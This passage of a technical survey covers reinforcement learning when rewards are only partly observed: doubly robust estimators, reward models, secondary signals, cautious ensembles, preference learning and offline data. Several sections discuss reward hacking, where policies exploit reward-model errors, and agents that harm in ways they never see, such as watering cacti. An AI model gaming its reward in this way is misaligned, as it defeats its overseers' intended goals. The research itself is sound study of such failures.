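The added variance is proportional to r², so the learner can reduce it by weighting only the difference between the reward and a baseline b, a value that rewards are usually close to. The learner then uses b + o · (r − b)/p. The average is still r, but the added variance is (r − b)² · (1 − p)/p. With r = 11, b = 10 and p = 0.1, the added variance falls from 1,089 to 9.

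Policy-gradient methods already subtract a baseline b, the return they normally expect, from the actual return. In language model training, b is often the average score of a group of answers. Adding b back for every action would favour none of them, so these methods can leave it out. A step whose reward was not seen then has no effect on the policy. An action whose harm is never visible is no longer treated as earning zero reward, but it still looks as good as the average action.

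The doubly robust estimator replaces the fixed baseline with a reward model's prediction:

Estimate = r̂ + o · (r − r̂)/p

In the example with r = 1 and r̂ = 0.8, this gives 0.8 when the reward is hidden and 0.8 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.8 when it is visible. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.36, compared with 9 for plain weighting. A more accurate model would reduce the variance further.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, analysed this estimator for recorded data that includes the reward only for the action taken. Here p is the probability of having taken that action. They tested the estimator on nine classification datasets with 4 to 26 possible labels. For each example, they revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was correct, and then estimated a classifier's error rate. Estimates from the reward model alone were much more biased. Weighting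 and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates were less noisy.

The name refers to what happens when the learner misjudges p. If it divides by p̂ instead of the true p, the average errors are:

- Weighting: −r · (1 − p/p̂)
- Doubly robust: (r̂ − r) · (1 − p/p̂)

Suppose the learner assumes p̂ = 0.1 but sees only 5% of rewards. Weighting then gives an average of 0.5 instead of the true 1, while the doubly robust estimator gives 0.9. The doubly robust estimator has zero error if either the reward model or the probability is correct, but if both are wrong, it can be worse than the reward model alone. If the learner sees 30% of rewards, for example, the doubly robust average is 1.4, which is further from 1 than the reward model's 0.8. For plain weighting, misjudging p by the same factor for every action only rescales the rewards, but misjudging it by different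 factors can change which action looks best.

These results also assume that the reward model was fitted on separate data. If a neural network fits every visible reward exactly, then r̂ = r on those steps and the correction is always zero, however wrong the network's other predictions are. Dudík and colleagues suggest splitting the data to avoid this. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that the policy must not depend on the samples used to evaluate it, a condition that fails when a learner repeatedly improves its policy on the same data.

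### What a reward model adds and risks

A reward model lets the learner use steps whose reward it did not see. If the model learns from graded answers what makes an answer good, it can score ungraded ones, and its predictions do not have the noise that comes from dividing by a small p. A reward model does not help in a plain bandit, where a step with no observed reward carries no information.

A reward model's errors are harder to remove than noise. Imputing rewards introduces a bias of (1 − p) · (r̂ − r), so when only 10% of rewards are observed (p = 0.1), 90% of the model's error remains. If the model rates an action 0.2 too low, it does so on every unseen step, and more unseen steps will not correct it. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for missing states, where imputation introduces bias but can reduce variance.

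Chen and colleagues show how imputed values can reinforce an early mistake. They replaced each missing outcome with a random success or failure, drawn at the treatment's estimated success rate. This largely corrected UCB's skewed allocation, but it harmed the Gittins index, a rule that explores less as its estimates become more certain. When the treatments had success rates of 80% and 90% and half of the outcomes were missing, the share of patients who received the better treatment fell from about 90% to 80%. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to estimates that are too low. If a treatment starts with a few unlucky results, outcomes drawn from its low estimate are then counted as more evidence that it works poorly.

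A policy also tends to exploit the model's errors because it favors the actions with the highest predictions. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.5, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will average about 0.65, or about 0.75 with 100 actions, but the chosen action still earns 0.5. In a larger task, the learner may find a harmful action that the model rates highly. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn of a similar danger, known as reward hacking, with badly designed reward functions.

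Even with these risks, discarding the unobserved steps or filling in zero for their rewards is not always better than using a reward model. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compare all three approaches in a simulated plant-watering task.

### When visibility depends on the reward

A reward model also reproduces any bias in the rewards it learns from. In the earlier example, a treatment cures half of all patients but appears to cure 80%, because 40 cured and 10 uncured patients out of every 100 return for evaluation. A model trained on those who return predicts an 80% cure rate for the missing patients too, so imputing gives the same wrong figure as discarding. Zero-filling gives 40%, and weighting by the overall return rate of 50% gives 80%.

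Online shops can have the opposite problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* gives the example of a customer who clicks on an advertisement on a phone and later buys the product on a computer. The shop may not connect the two, so its data can lack valuable purchases but still include clicks that lead to nothing.

The same paper tests these ways of handling missing rewards on records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, each covering ten four-hour periods. The reward was the improvement in a score for organ failure. All rewards were known, but the researchers hid some, mainly low ones, and then estimated the value of a treatment policy. With all rewards visible, the estimates were 2.94 and 2.32 in the two cases below. These estimates differ because the policy reduces doses after a missing reward.

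| Treatment | Error with 20% of rewards hidden | Error with 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.59 | 9.44 |
| Weighting, with estimated probabilities | 1.20 | 9.59 |
| Impute | 3.27 | 17.70 |
| Bridge function | 0.05 | 2.66 |

In simulations, imputing the missing rewards did worst. Its errors compounded because each step's estimate depends on the estimates for later steps. It did better when the reward was a nearly linear function of the state, which is easier to predict.

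The bridge function is the paper's own method and uses the next state as a clue to the missing reward. In the 100-patient example, suppose 90% of cured patients and 20% of the others have a normal temperature the next day, whether or not they return for evaluation. The learner can work out these percentages from the patients who return. It then finds one value for a normal temperature and one for a fever, such that the values average 1 for cured patients and 0 for the others:

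- 0.9 · normal + 0.1 · fever = 1
- 0.2 · normal + 0.8 · fever = 0

The solution is about 1.14 for a normal temperature and −0.29 for a fever. Among the 50 missing patients, 34% have a normal temperature on average, so the filled-in values average 0.2, which matches these patients' true cure rate. The overall estimate is (40 + 50 × 0.2)/100 = 50%.

The method fails if, among patients with the same outcome, temperature affects who returns. It also becomes noisy if the clue is weak. With percentages of 55% and 45%, for example, the two values would be 5.5 and −4.5. In the sepsis test with 80% of rewards hidden, the method's error was still larger than the value it was estimating.

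### Using secondary signals

*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) uses secondary signals that are always visible. A video platform may rarely receive a rating, its target reward, but it always records how long someone watched. The learner improves a policy using records of another policy's choices, which is called off-policy learning. Each record contains a situation x, an action a, secondary signals s and sometimes the target reward r.

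One simple approach uses only the visible target rewards, weighted by 1/p. It is called r-IPS without a reward model and r-DR with one. A second simple approach, with versions called s-IPS and s-DR, replaces the target reward with a combination of the secondary signals. It can use every record, but it optimises the wrong goal if the signals do not match the target.

Their own method, HyPeR, uses the secondary signals to improve the prediction of the target reward. Before the policy-gradient update, it gives each record the value:

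q̂_new + w · [q̂(x, a, s) − q̂(x, a)] + (o/p) · w · [r − q̂(x, a, s)]

Here q̂_new is the reward predicted for the new policy, and w is the new policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the old policy's. The second term updates the prediction using the secondary signals, and the third corrects it whenever the target reward is observed.

Suppose w = 1 and p = 0.2, and the model predicts a rating of 0.5 for a video. The viewer watches to the end, which raises the prediction to 0.8, and the true rating is 0.9. HyPeR uses 0.8 if the rating is hidden and 0.8 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.3 if it is visible. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 0.9, and the variance from missing ratings is 0.04. Without the secondary signals, the variance would be 0.64. Takehi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are correct, and that the signals reduce its variance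 if they improve the predictions.

If the platform also values the secondary signals themselves, it might give them a weight of 0.3 in its goal and the target reward a weight of 0.7. HyPeR can train with a higher weight on the secondary signals than the one in the goal. This adds bias but reduces noise, because those signals are never missing.

The synthetic tests used 2,000 records, ten actions and five secondary signals, with 20% of target rewards visible by default. Across 100 runs, HyPeR had the best combined score at every observation rate. When few target rewards were visible, giving the secondary signals some weight improved the target score. Methods that used only a reward model did much worse than weighting or doubly robust methods.

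HyPeR also scored higher than r-DR when it optimised only the target reward. But Takehi and colleagues' version of r-DR ignores records whose reward is hidden. Part of HyPeR's advantage may therefore come from using those records at all, rather than from the secondary signals. Their variance proof compares HyPeR with a stronger version of r-DR that makes a prediction for every record.

They also used data from a video platform where 1,411 users had watched all 3,317 videos. The target reward was the time watched divided by the video's length. HyPeR again beat the simpler methods, and the best training weight for the secondary signals depended on how much data was available:

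| Target rewards visible | Records | True weight in the goal | Best training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

In practice, the learner has to choose this weight from its own data. Its choice averaged 0.55 with 500 records, which was too low, and 0.43 with 16,000, which was too high.

This test was easier than most real problems because two of the four secondary signals came directly from the target reward. One showed whether the user had watched for at least twice the video's length, and the other whether they had watched less than half, so the learner always knew when a hidden reward was very high or very low. The framework also assumes that whether a reward is visible depends only on the situation, so the tests did not include actions that hide their own harm.

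## Can a deep agent guess rewards it has never seen?

A reward model can predict a hidden reward if the agent has seen rewards in similar situations. It is less obvious what the model will predict in a part of the world where every reward is hidden. Mohammedalamen and Bowling study this with a simulated plant-watering robot that learns with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning.

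The robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants in random positions. An episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step the robot can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or water. Watering a dry plant earns 1 point, watering a wet plant loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. Each plant starts fully dry and needs two waterings, so these initial waterings are worth 16 points in total. Each step also has a 5% chance of making a random plant drier, which adds at most about five points per episode.

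The network's input is an 11 × 11 window centred on the robot, with six numbers for each cell. Three encode the type of plant, and the other three show the robot, the walls and the plant's dryness. Mohammedalamen and Bowling count more than 10^21 possible states, far too many to store in a table.

Two networks learn at the same time. The reward model learns only from visible rewards and predicts the reward from the robot's view and action. The Q-network learns from every step and uses this prediction as the environment reward. The Q-network also receives the monitor's state, which the reward model does not need.

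### Paying to see the reward

In one version of the task, the robot can ask to be monitored at any step, and each time it asks, it sees the true reward but loses 0.2 points. If it asked at every step, it would lose 20 points per episode, about as much as a perfect robot earns from watering. The best policy is to water the plants without ever asking, but the robot has to ask for a while to learn this.

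With the reward model, the robot came close to the best possible return and quickly stopped asking. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling counted hidden rewards as zero, it learnt to ask at every step. When they discarded the steps with hidden rewards, it asked only when it watered. With the best settings for each method, the area under the training curve, which summarises reward throughout training, was 20.0 for the reward model, 14.3 for counting hidden rewards as zero and −0.9 for discarding those steps.

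Under zero-filling, watering a dry plant appears to earn 0.8 with a request and nothing without one, so the robot gives up 0.2 to see a reward it would have earned anyway. This does not explain why it also made requests while moving, when the true reward is zero and a request subtracts 0.2. Under discarding, the Q-network never trains on actions taken without a request, so its values for those actions are little more than guesses.

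The robot can easily see rewards in this task because a request always works. Early in training, half of its random actions include a request, so it collects plenty of rewards without the planned exploration needed in tasks with buttons or absent experts.

### Half a room without rewards

The next version removes the choice. Each half of the room contains four plants, and the robot sees every reward in the left half and none in the right. The problem is formally unsolvable, because watering the plants on the right could be harmful and the robot would have no way to tell.

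The robot with the reward model nevertheless watered properly on both sides and earned almost as much on the right as on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small difference to the walls, which make some views on the right look unfamiliar. They also compare the model's errors on the two sides:

Overgeneralisation ratio = average squared error where rewards are hidden / average squared error where they are visible

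A ratio near 1 means that the predictions are as good without visible rewards as with them. Here it was 1.004.

With zero-filling, the robot ignored the plants on the right and often spilt water on the floor. With discarding, it watered some plants on the right but avoided those near walls. The agent in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, which assumes the worst about any reward it can never see, would avoid the entire right half and miss about half the available points.

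### Why the guess fails for cacti

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus loses 1 point, but the robot never sees this penalty. Its input distinguishes cacti (type code [0, 1, 1]) from ordinary plants ([1, 1, 0]), yet it watered cacti about as often as the plants beside them. At equal rates, its losses on cacti would roughly cancel its gains from dry plants on that side. The zero-filling robot watered neither the cacti nor the plants beside them.

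A simplified reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts the reward for watering a cell from the three numbers in the type code, x₁, x₂ and x₃:

Prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Bare floor has the code [0, 0, 0] and a reward of −0.2, so b = −0.2. A dry plant has a reward of 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1.2. On the left, x₃ is zero in every cell the robot can water, so any value of w₃ fits the visible rewards. The smallest weights that fit are w₁ = w₂ = 0.6 and w₃ = 0, and training that starts from zero weights finds these. The predicted reward for a cactus is then −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which is high enough to make watering look worthwhile.

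In the half-room without cacti, the plants on the right have the same code as those on the left, so the weights that matter are already correct. Seeing more rewards for ordinary plants would improve those weights but never determine w₃. The real network is more complicated, but its errors followed the same pattern, falling almost to zero on plants in both halves and staying high on cacti.

The overgeneralisation ratio in this version was about two billion, with a stated uncertainty more than 30,000 times that size. The ratio is so unstable because its denominator, the error on visible rewards, was almost zero. It is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the robot did.

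### Plants of an unknown type

In the last version, the left half contains both plants and cacti, so the robot can learn about the penalty. The right half adds four plants of unknown types, whose codes are the five combinations that the robot has never watered on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting weights and used them to make the robot cautious.

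Their method, called k-of-N, draws N of the reward models at random and averages only the k lowest predictions. It repeats this 50 times and trains the robot on the overall average, which makes the robot cautious only where the models disagree. If seven out of ten models predict 0.8 for watering an unknown plant and three predict −0.5, the average of all ten is 0.41, the average of the lowest five is 0.02, and the lowest is −0.5. For a familiar dry plant, all ten predictions are close to 1, so the choice of models makes little difference.

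The table shows how many times per episode the robot watered each type of plant. For comparison, the second column shows results from the simplified reward model above, now with cacti among the visible rewards. This adds the condition w₂ + w₃ = −0.8, and the smallest weights that fit are about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93.

| Type of plant | Simplified prediction | One reward model | Average of 10 | Lowest 5 of 10 | Lowest 1 of 10 |
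|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 1.00 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 1.00 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| [0, 1, 0] | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| [1, 0, 1] | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| [0, 0, 1] | −1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one reward model, the only unknown type the robot watered often was [1, 0, 0], the exact opposite of a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this type a "super-plant". The most cautious policy watered it about a fifth as often, but the single-model figure of 4.01 is very uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02), so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

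Averaging ten models also produced most of the reduction. Using the lowest prediction instead of the average cut the watering of [1, 0, 0] by a further 39%, but it also cut the watering of ordinary plants by about 12%. The robot that used the lowest prediction still watered ordinary plants more often than the robot with one reward model, probably because an ensemble is usually more accurate than any one of its members.

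Mohammedalamen and Bowling did not try the ensemble in the room where cacti appear only on the right. It would help there only if some models happened to predict a penalty for cacti. If they all predicted about 0.4, the lowest prediction would still favour watering.

These results all come from one small simulated world and one learning algorithm, with 10 training runs per method in the first three versions and 30 in the last. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave policy-gradient methods to future work. After about six million training steps, the robot that had learnt not to ask for monitoring began asking again, and its score fell. The half-room scores also declined after five to seven million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks gradually lose their ability to learn, but have not tested this.

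### When disagreement produces caution

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and tested it on image recognition. The agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct.

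An agent with a single reward model asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The agent names a digit instead if any one of the ten other predictions exceeds 0.25. A cautious agent that used the worst of 20 models asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures but only 2% of real digits. It asked for help on 68% of the pictures of letters, and most of the letters it didn't ask about looked like digits, such as "o" and "s".

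The 89% figure depends on choosing the worst model separately for each picture. In this earlier version of k-of-N, the algorithm ranks the reward models by the return the current policy would earn under them. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues ranked the models by their average over all the clothing pictures, the agent asked for help only 29% of the time. A model that gives a low score on one picture may give a high score on another, so averaging hides much of the disagreement.

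The agent had to learn from its training data that asking for help was safe. The reward for asking was the same for every training picture, so each network learnt to ignore the picture and predict about 0.25. The networks therefore made similar predictions for this action on clothing too, while their predictions for the other actions differed. With slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the digit pictures, the networks had not learnt that asking for help always gave the same reward, and using the worst model no longer made the agent cautious. With 10% of the pictures, the agent was cautious again, even more so than with all of them. An agent that sees too few rewards may therefore lack the caution it needs to handle the rewards it hasn't seen.

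The agent can also become cautious about a harm it has seen only in other settings. In a simulated driving task, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but were on the road during testing. Some reward models also penalized hitting obstacles on the road. Policies optimized with more weight on the worst-case models drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while those optimized for the average across models almost always drove at full speed. The algorithm required an exact model of how the car moved and kept a separate entry for every state.

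There are other ways to turn disagreement into a lower reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula, in which E is the average over the reward models' predictions r:

Cautious reward = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

This equals the plain average when β is very large and approaches the lowest prediction as β approaches zero. For the ten predictions in the example above, β = 0.5 gives about 0.02, the same as the average of the lowest five. In language model training, β is also the strength of the penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards on which either the models or the human graders disagree. In grid worlds, this made the agent exploit errors in its reward 93.6% less often.

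### Learning the reward from successful behaviour

An older approach infers the missing rewards from the agent's own successes. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, considers a robot that can measure its reward in the laboratory but not in the wider world. It first learns a good policy in the laboratory and records its behaviour. It then practises in the wider world and looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, on the assumption that:

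Probability of a run ∝ e^(total reward of the run)

A run with 2 more points of reward is therefore about seven times as likely. The algorithm, S3G, raises the predicted reward of the recorded successes relative to that of the robot's current attempts, improves the policy under the new predictions, and repeats both steps. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one also learns from experience without visible rewards, because it learns to distinguish the recorded successes from the robot's attempts in the wider world.

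Finn and colleagues tested S3G in simulated control tasks. One robot had to get past a taller obstacle than in the laboratory, another had to move a heavier arm, and a cheetah-like robot had to jump a 0.5-metre wall after learning to jump 0.2 metres. The table shows success rates across conditions from both the laboratory and the wider world.

| Task | Laboratory policy only | Ordinary reward model | S3G | True reward in the wider world |
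|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In two of the three tasks, a robot that kept training with an ordinary reward model did worse than one that stopped learning when it left the laboratory. But in those two tasks, the robot also did worse with the true reward than with S3G. So part of S3G's advantage came from rewards that were easier to learn from, not from more accurate guesses. The laboratory and the wider world also differed only in degree, such as in the height of a wall, and neither contained anything like a cactus.

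### Reward models far from their data

Training can also lead an agent away from the situations in which its reward model is accurate. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but that no single error threshold works for every set of training data. Suppose only 1% of the training examples involve cacti, and the model predicts a reward of 1 for them instead of −1. The average squared error is only 0.04, but an agent that follows the model may water cacti all day. They also show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

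Something similar happens when a language model writes many answers and a reward model picks the best. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers, because a larger pool contains more unusual answers that the reward model overrates. To penalize such answers, they trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers and subtracted its errors, which are larger on unusual answers, from the reward model's score. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

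They also applied this penalty, which they had trained only on GSM8K, to the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. When choosing among 512 answers, the reward model alone got 1.7% right, and adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%. Picking the answer with the smallest penalty, without the reward model, got 22.1% right, so using the reward model's scores made the choices worse on these tasks.

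How well a learned reward generalizes depends on what changes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a language model agent will succeed at a task. When tested on new agents, the model ranked a success above a failure about 80% of the time after training on one other agent. Training on two raised this to 84%, close to the 86% it achieved on familiar agents. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, it did no better than an untrained network, however many other sets it had trained on. In robotics, *RoboScape-R* (2025) found that a learned reward gave meaningless values in a new scene. A reward based on a model of how scenes change over time, trained on far more data, still worked there. In *MemReward* (2026), a reward predictor worked well on three new sets of questions by linking each question to similar ones from its training data.

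Many methods for learning from recorded data keep the policy close to the behaviour in that data. This caution may not make the agent safer when it later learns from new experience, although that is often assumed. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that, in language models trained to reason, more conservative training on recorded data made the models exploit the reward model's errors more once they began learning from their own answers.

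## How many observed rewards do deep agents need in control and games?

A reward model is reliable only near the situations it has learnt from, so an agent's success depends on how many rewards it sees and in which situations. Researchers describe the amount by the observation rate, the number of labels or the total number of environment steps, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose one agent trains for ten million steps and observes 1% of its rewards, while another trains for ten thousand steps and observes 50%. The first agent observes 100,000 rewards and the second observes 5,000. If both use these rewards to estimate the same average reward, the first agent's error is about √20, or 4.5, times smaller. The first agent has also seen 1,000 times as many state transitions.

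The number of reward labels determines how much the feedback costs and how accurately the agent can learn the rewards. The number of steps limits how well it can learn the environment. The observation rate determines how much of the training relies on predicted rewards. At a rate of 1%, a learner that imputes missing rewards uses a predicted reward in 99 of every 100 updates, however many labels the predictor was trained on.

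Labels also differ in how much information they provide. A label may be the reward for one step, the total reward for a short clip, or a judgement of which of two clips is better. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison of two clips provides at most one bit of information. A thousand comparisons are therefore not the same amount of feedback as a thousand rewards.

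### Few experiments hide rewards at random

The most direct test would be to train a standard deep learning algorithm while hiding each reward with a fixed probability, then plot the final score against the observation rate. Suitable algorithms include DQN, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns both a policy and a Q-function. Few clean experiments of this kind exist. The experiment with the 50% random monitor described earlier used tables instead of neural networks and never hid rewards of zero.

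Research on missing data in reinforcement learning mostly concerns information other than rewards. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (2019) trains PPO on simulated robots while hiding parts of the state at several rates. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* also assumes that the agent sees every reward. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing intermittent rewards, with SAC agents that consult a simulated adviser never, at random or at every step. But an agent that never consults the adviser still receives the ordinary reward, so the experiment measures the benefit of extra advice.

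Chaudhari and colleagues come closest to a full sweep, labelling between 10% and 90% of the states in recorded data. They trained Q-learning agents on small tasks and filled in the missing rewards with a constant. The table shows the average return over 100 runs when they chose the labelled states uniformly at random. The last column shows the return with the best possible choice of 10% of states, calculated from the gaps they report.

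| Task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Tree | 5.7 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Two rooms | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cliff | −1,157 | −1,275 | −1,236 | −956 | −426 | −96 |

In the first three tasks, labelling half of the states at random gave 70–75% of the highest return. In the cliff task, labelling 90% at random still led to heavy losses, but labelling a well-chosen 10% avoided most of them. The observation rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will do.

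These percentages also differ from the observation rate p, because labelling a state reveals its reward on every recorded visit. Labelling 10% of states could therefore reveal the rewards on half of the steps or almost none. The results also do not show whether regret grows as √(1/p), as predicted for bandits, because the experiments evaluated the final policy and not the reward lost during learning. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested four simplified Atari games, in which no method of choosing states was consistently best.

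### Learning from comparisons of short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that deep agents can learn from little feedback. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learnt from these choices, and a policy-gradient method trained the agent at every step on the model's predicted rewards instead of actual ones.

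The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and the predicted totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips give the probability that the person prefers clip 1:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the predictions to make the person's actual choices more probable. To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%. The comparisons show only which clip is better, so the predicted rewards have no natural scale and the researchers had to set one.

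In Atari games, the agents trained for 50 million steps with 5,500 human comparisons, or about one comparison for every 9,000 steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps. That is 0.55% of the total, consistent with the paper's claim of feedback on less than 1% of interactions.

The researchers also ran the method with simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. They compared these agents with a fully observed baseline trained on the game's own reward.

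| Game | Simulated answers compared with the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Substantial improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Difficult to learn with either |

Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and simulated answers often achieved the same results with 40% fewer labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of this game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, human answers worked better than the true reward. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely gets any reward. But people also favoured clips in which the agent made progress towards overtaking.

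Control tasks needed fewer labels. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents came close to the baseline with 700 simulated comparisons, although training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward. On most tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. Human answers did better than simulated ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

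A reward model can therefore make learning easier as well as replace missing rewards, and the difference from the baseline reflects both effects. The same method taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. That task had no programmed reward, so it has no baseline.

### What mattered besides the number of labels

Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on clips' true total rewards instead of comparisons, which is closer to the problem of unobserved rewards. Although true totals contain more information, they worked much worse than comparisons in the robotics tasks, probably because rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers recorded little more than whether each reward was positive or negative, neither kind of label was consistently better.

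The timing of the labels mattered too. In the Atari experiments, the researchers collected 500 comparisons before training and then gradually reduced the labelling rate, to half its initial value after 5 million steps and a tenth after 45 million. When they collected all the labels at the beginning, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learnt to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play indefinitely.

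A deep agent keeps reaching situations that did not occur at the start, so it should not make all its reward queries first and then stop, as an agent should in a bandit with fixed rewards. If it trains ten times as long on the same labels, it loses no information, but the labels may describe behaviour it has since abandoned.

Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per step. Single frames were much less helpful than clips in the robotics tasks, even though people took nearly as long to judge them. A researcher would therefore use longer clips to save human time but shorter ones to minimise the share of steps labelled.

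### Recorded data with 1% of the rewards

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on recorded experience. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested methods for training when most of the records have no reward. Their simplest method gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which is zero after rescaling.

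They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The records came from a random, medium or expert policy. On this benchmark, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. In the table, "selected zero-fill" means the learner adds only the unlabelled steps whose value it estimates to be high compared with the labelled ones.

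| Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Discard | Zero-fill | Selected zero-fill | True reward for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |
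| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |

Every row has about the same observation rate and the same number of labels, and only the behaviour in the data differs, yet the zero-fill score ranges from 9.9 to 108.4.

In the first row, the same policy produced the labelled and unlabelled steps, as in a random spot-check, so setting the missing rewards to zero only rescales the average rewards. The unlabelled steps still help the agent learn where its actions lead. With 1% of the rewards, it reached 97% of the score achieved with all rewards observed.

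This success is partly due to the use of offline methods, which penalise a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour because they cannot test the results of doing so. Yu and colleagues analyse an objective in which the learner maximises the estimated return minus a penalty for such departures. Shrinking every reward to 1% of its value has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty 100 times as strong. The agent then stays close to the data, which does little harm if an expert produced it.

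This also explains the scores in the rows where the labels come from poor behaviour and the unlabelled steps come from an expert. An agent can score well there just by imitating the expert, so these scores do not show that it learnt much about the reward from its labels.

Zero-filling did worse than discarding in two rows, for different reasons. With expert labels and medium unlabelled data, using the true rewards for everything gave almost the same low score, so the additional data caused the drop, not the zeros. With medium labels and random unlabelled data, the true rewards gave 38.9 and zeros only 9.9, so the wrong rewards caused the drop. Selecting which unlabelled steps to use recovered most of the lost score in both cases.

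Yu and colleagues give a further reason why assigning zero rewards to unlabelled steps can be worthwhile in long tasks. In their analysis, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's effective length, while the error from wrong rewards grows only linearly. Adding many unlabelled steps can therefore reduce the error from limited data by more than it increases the error from wrong rewards.

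### When zeros beat predicted rewards

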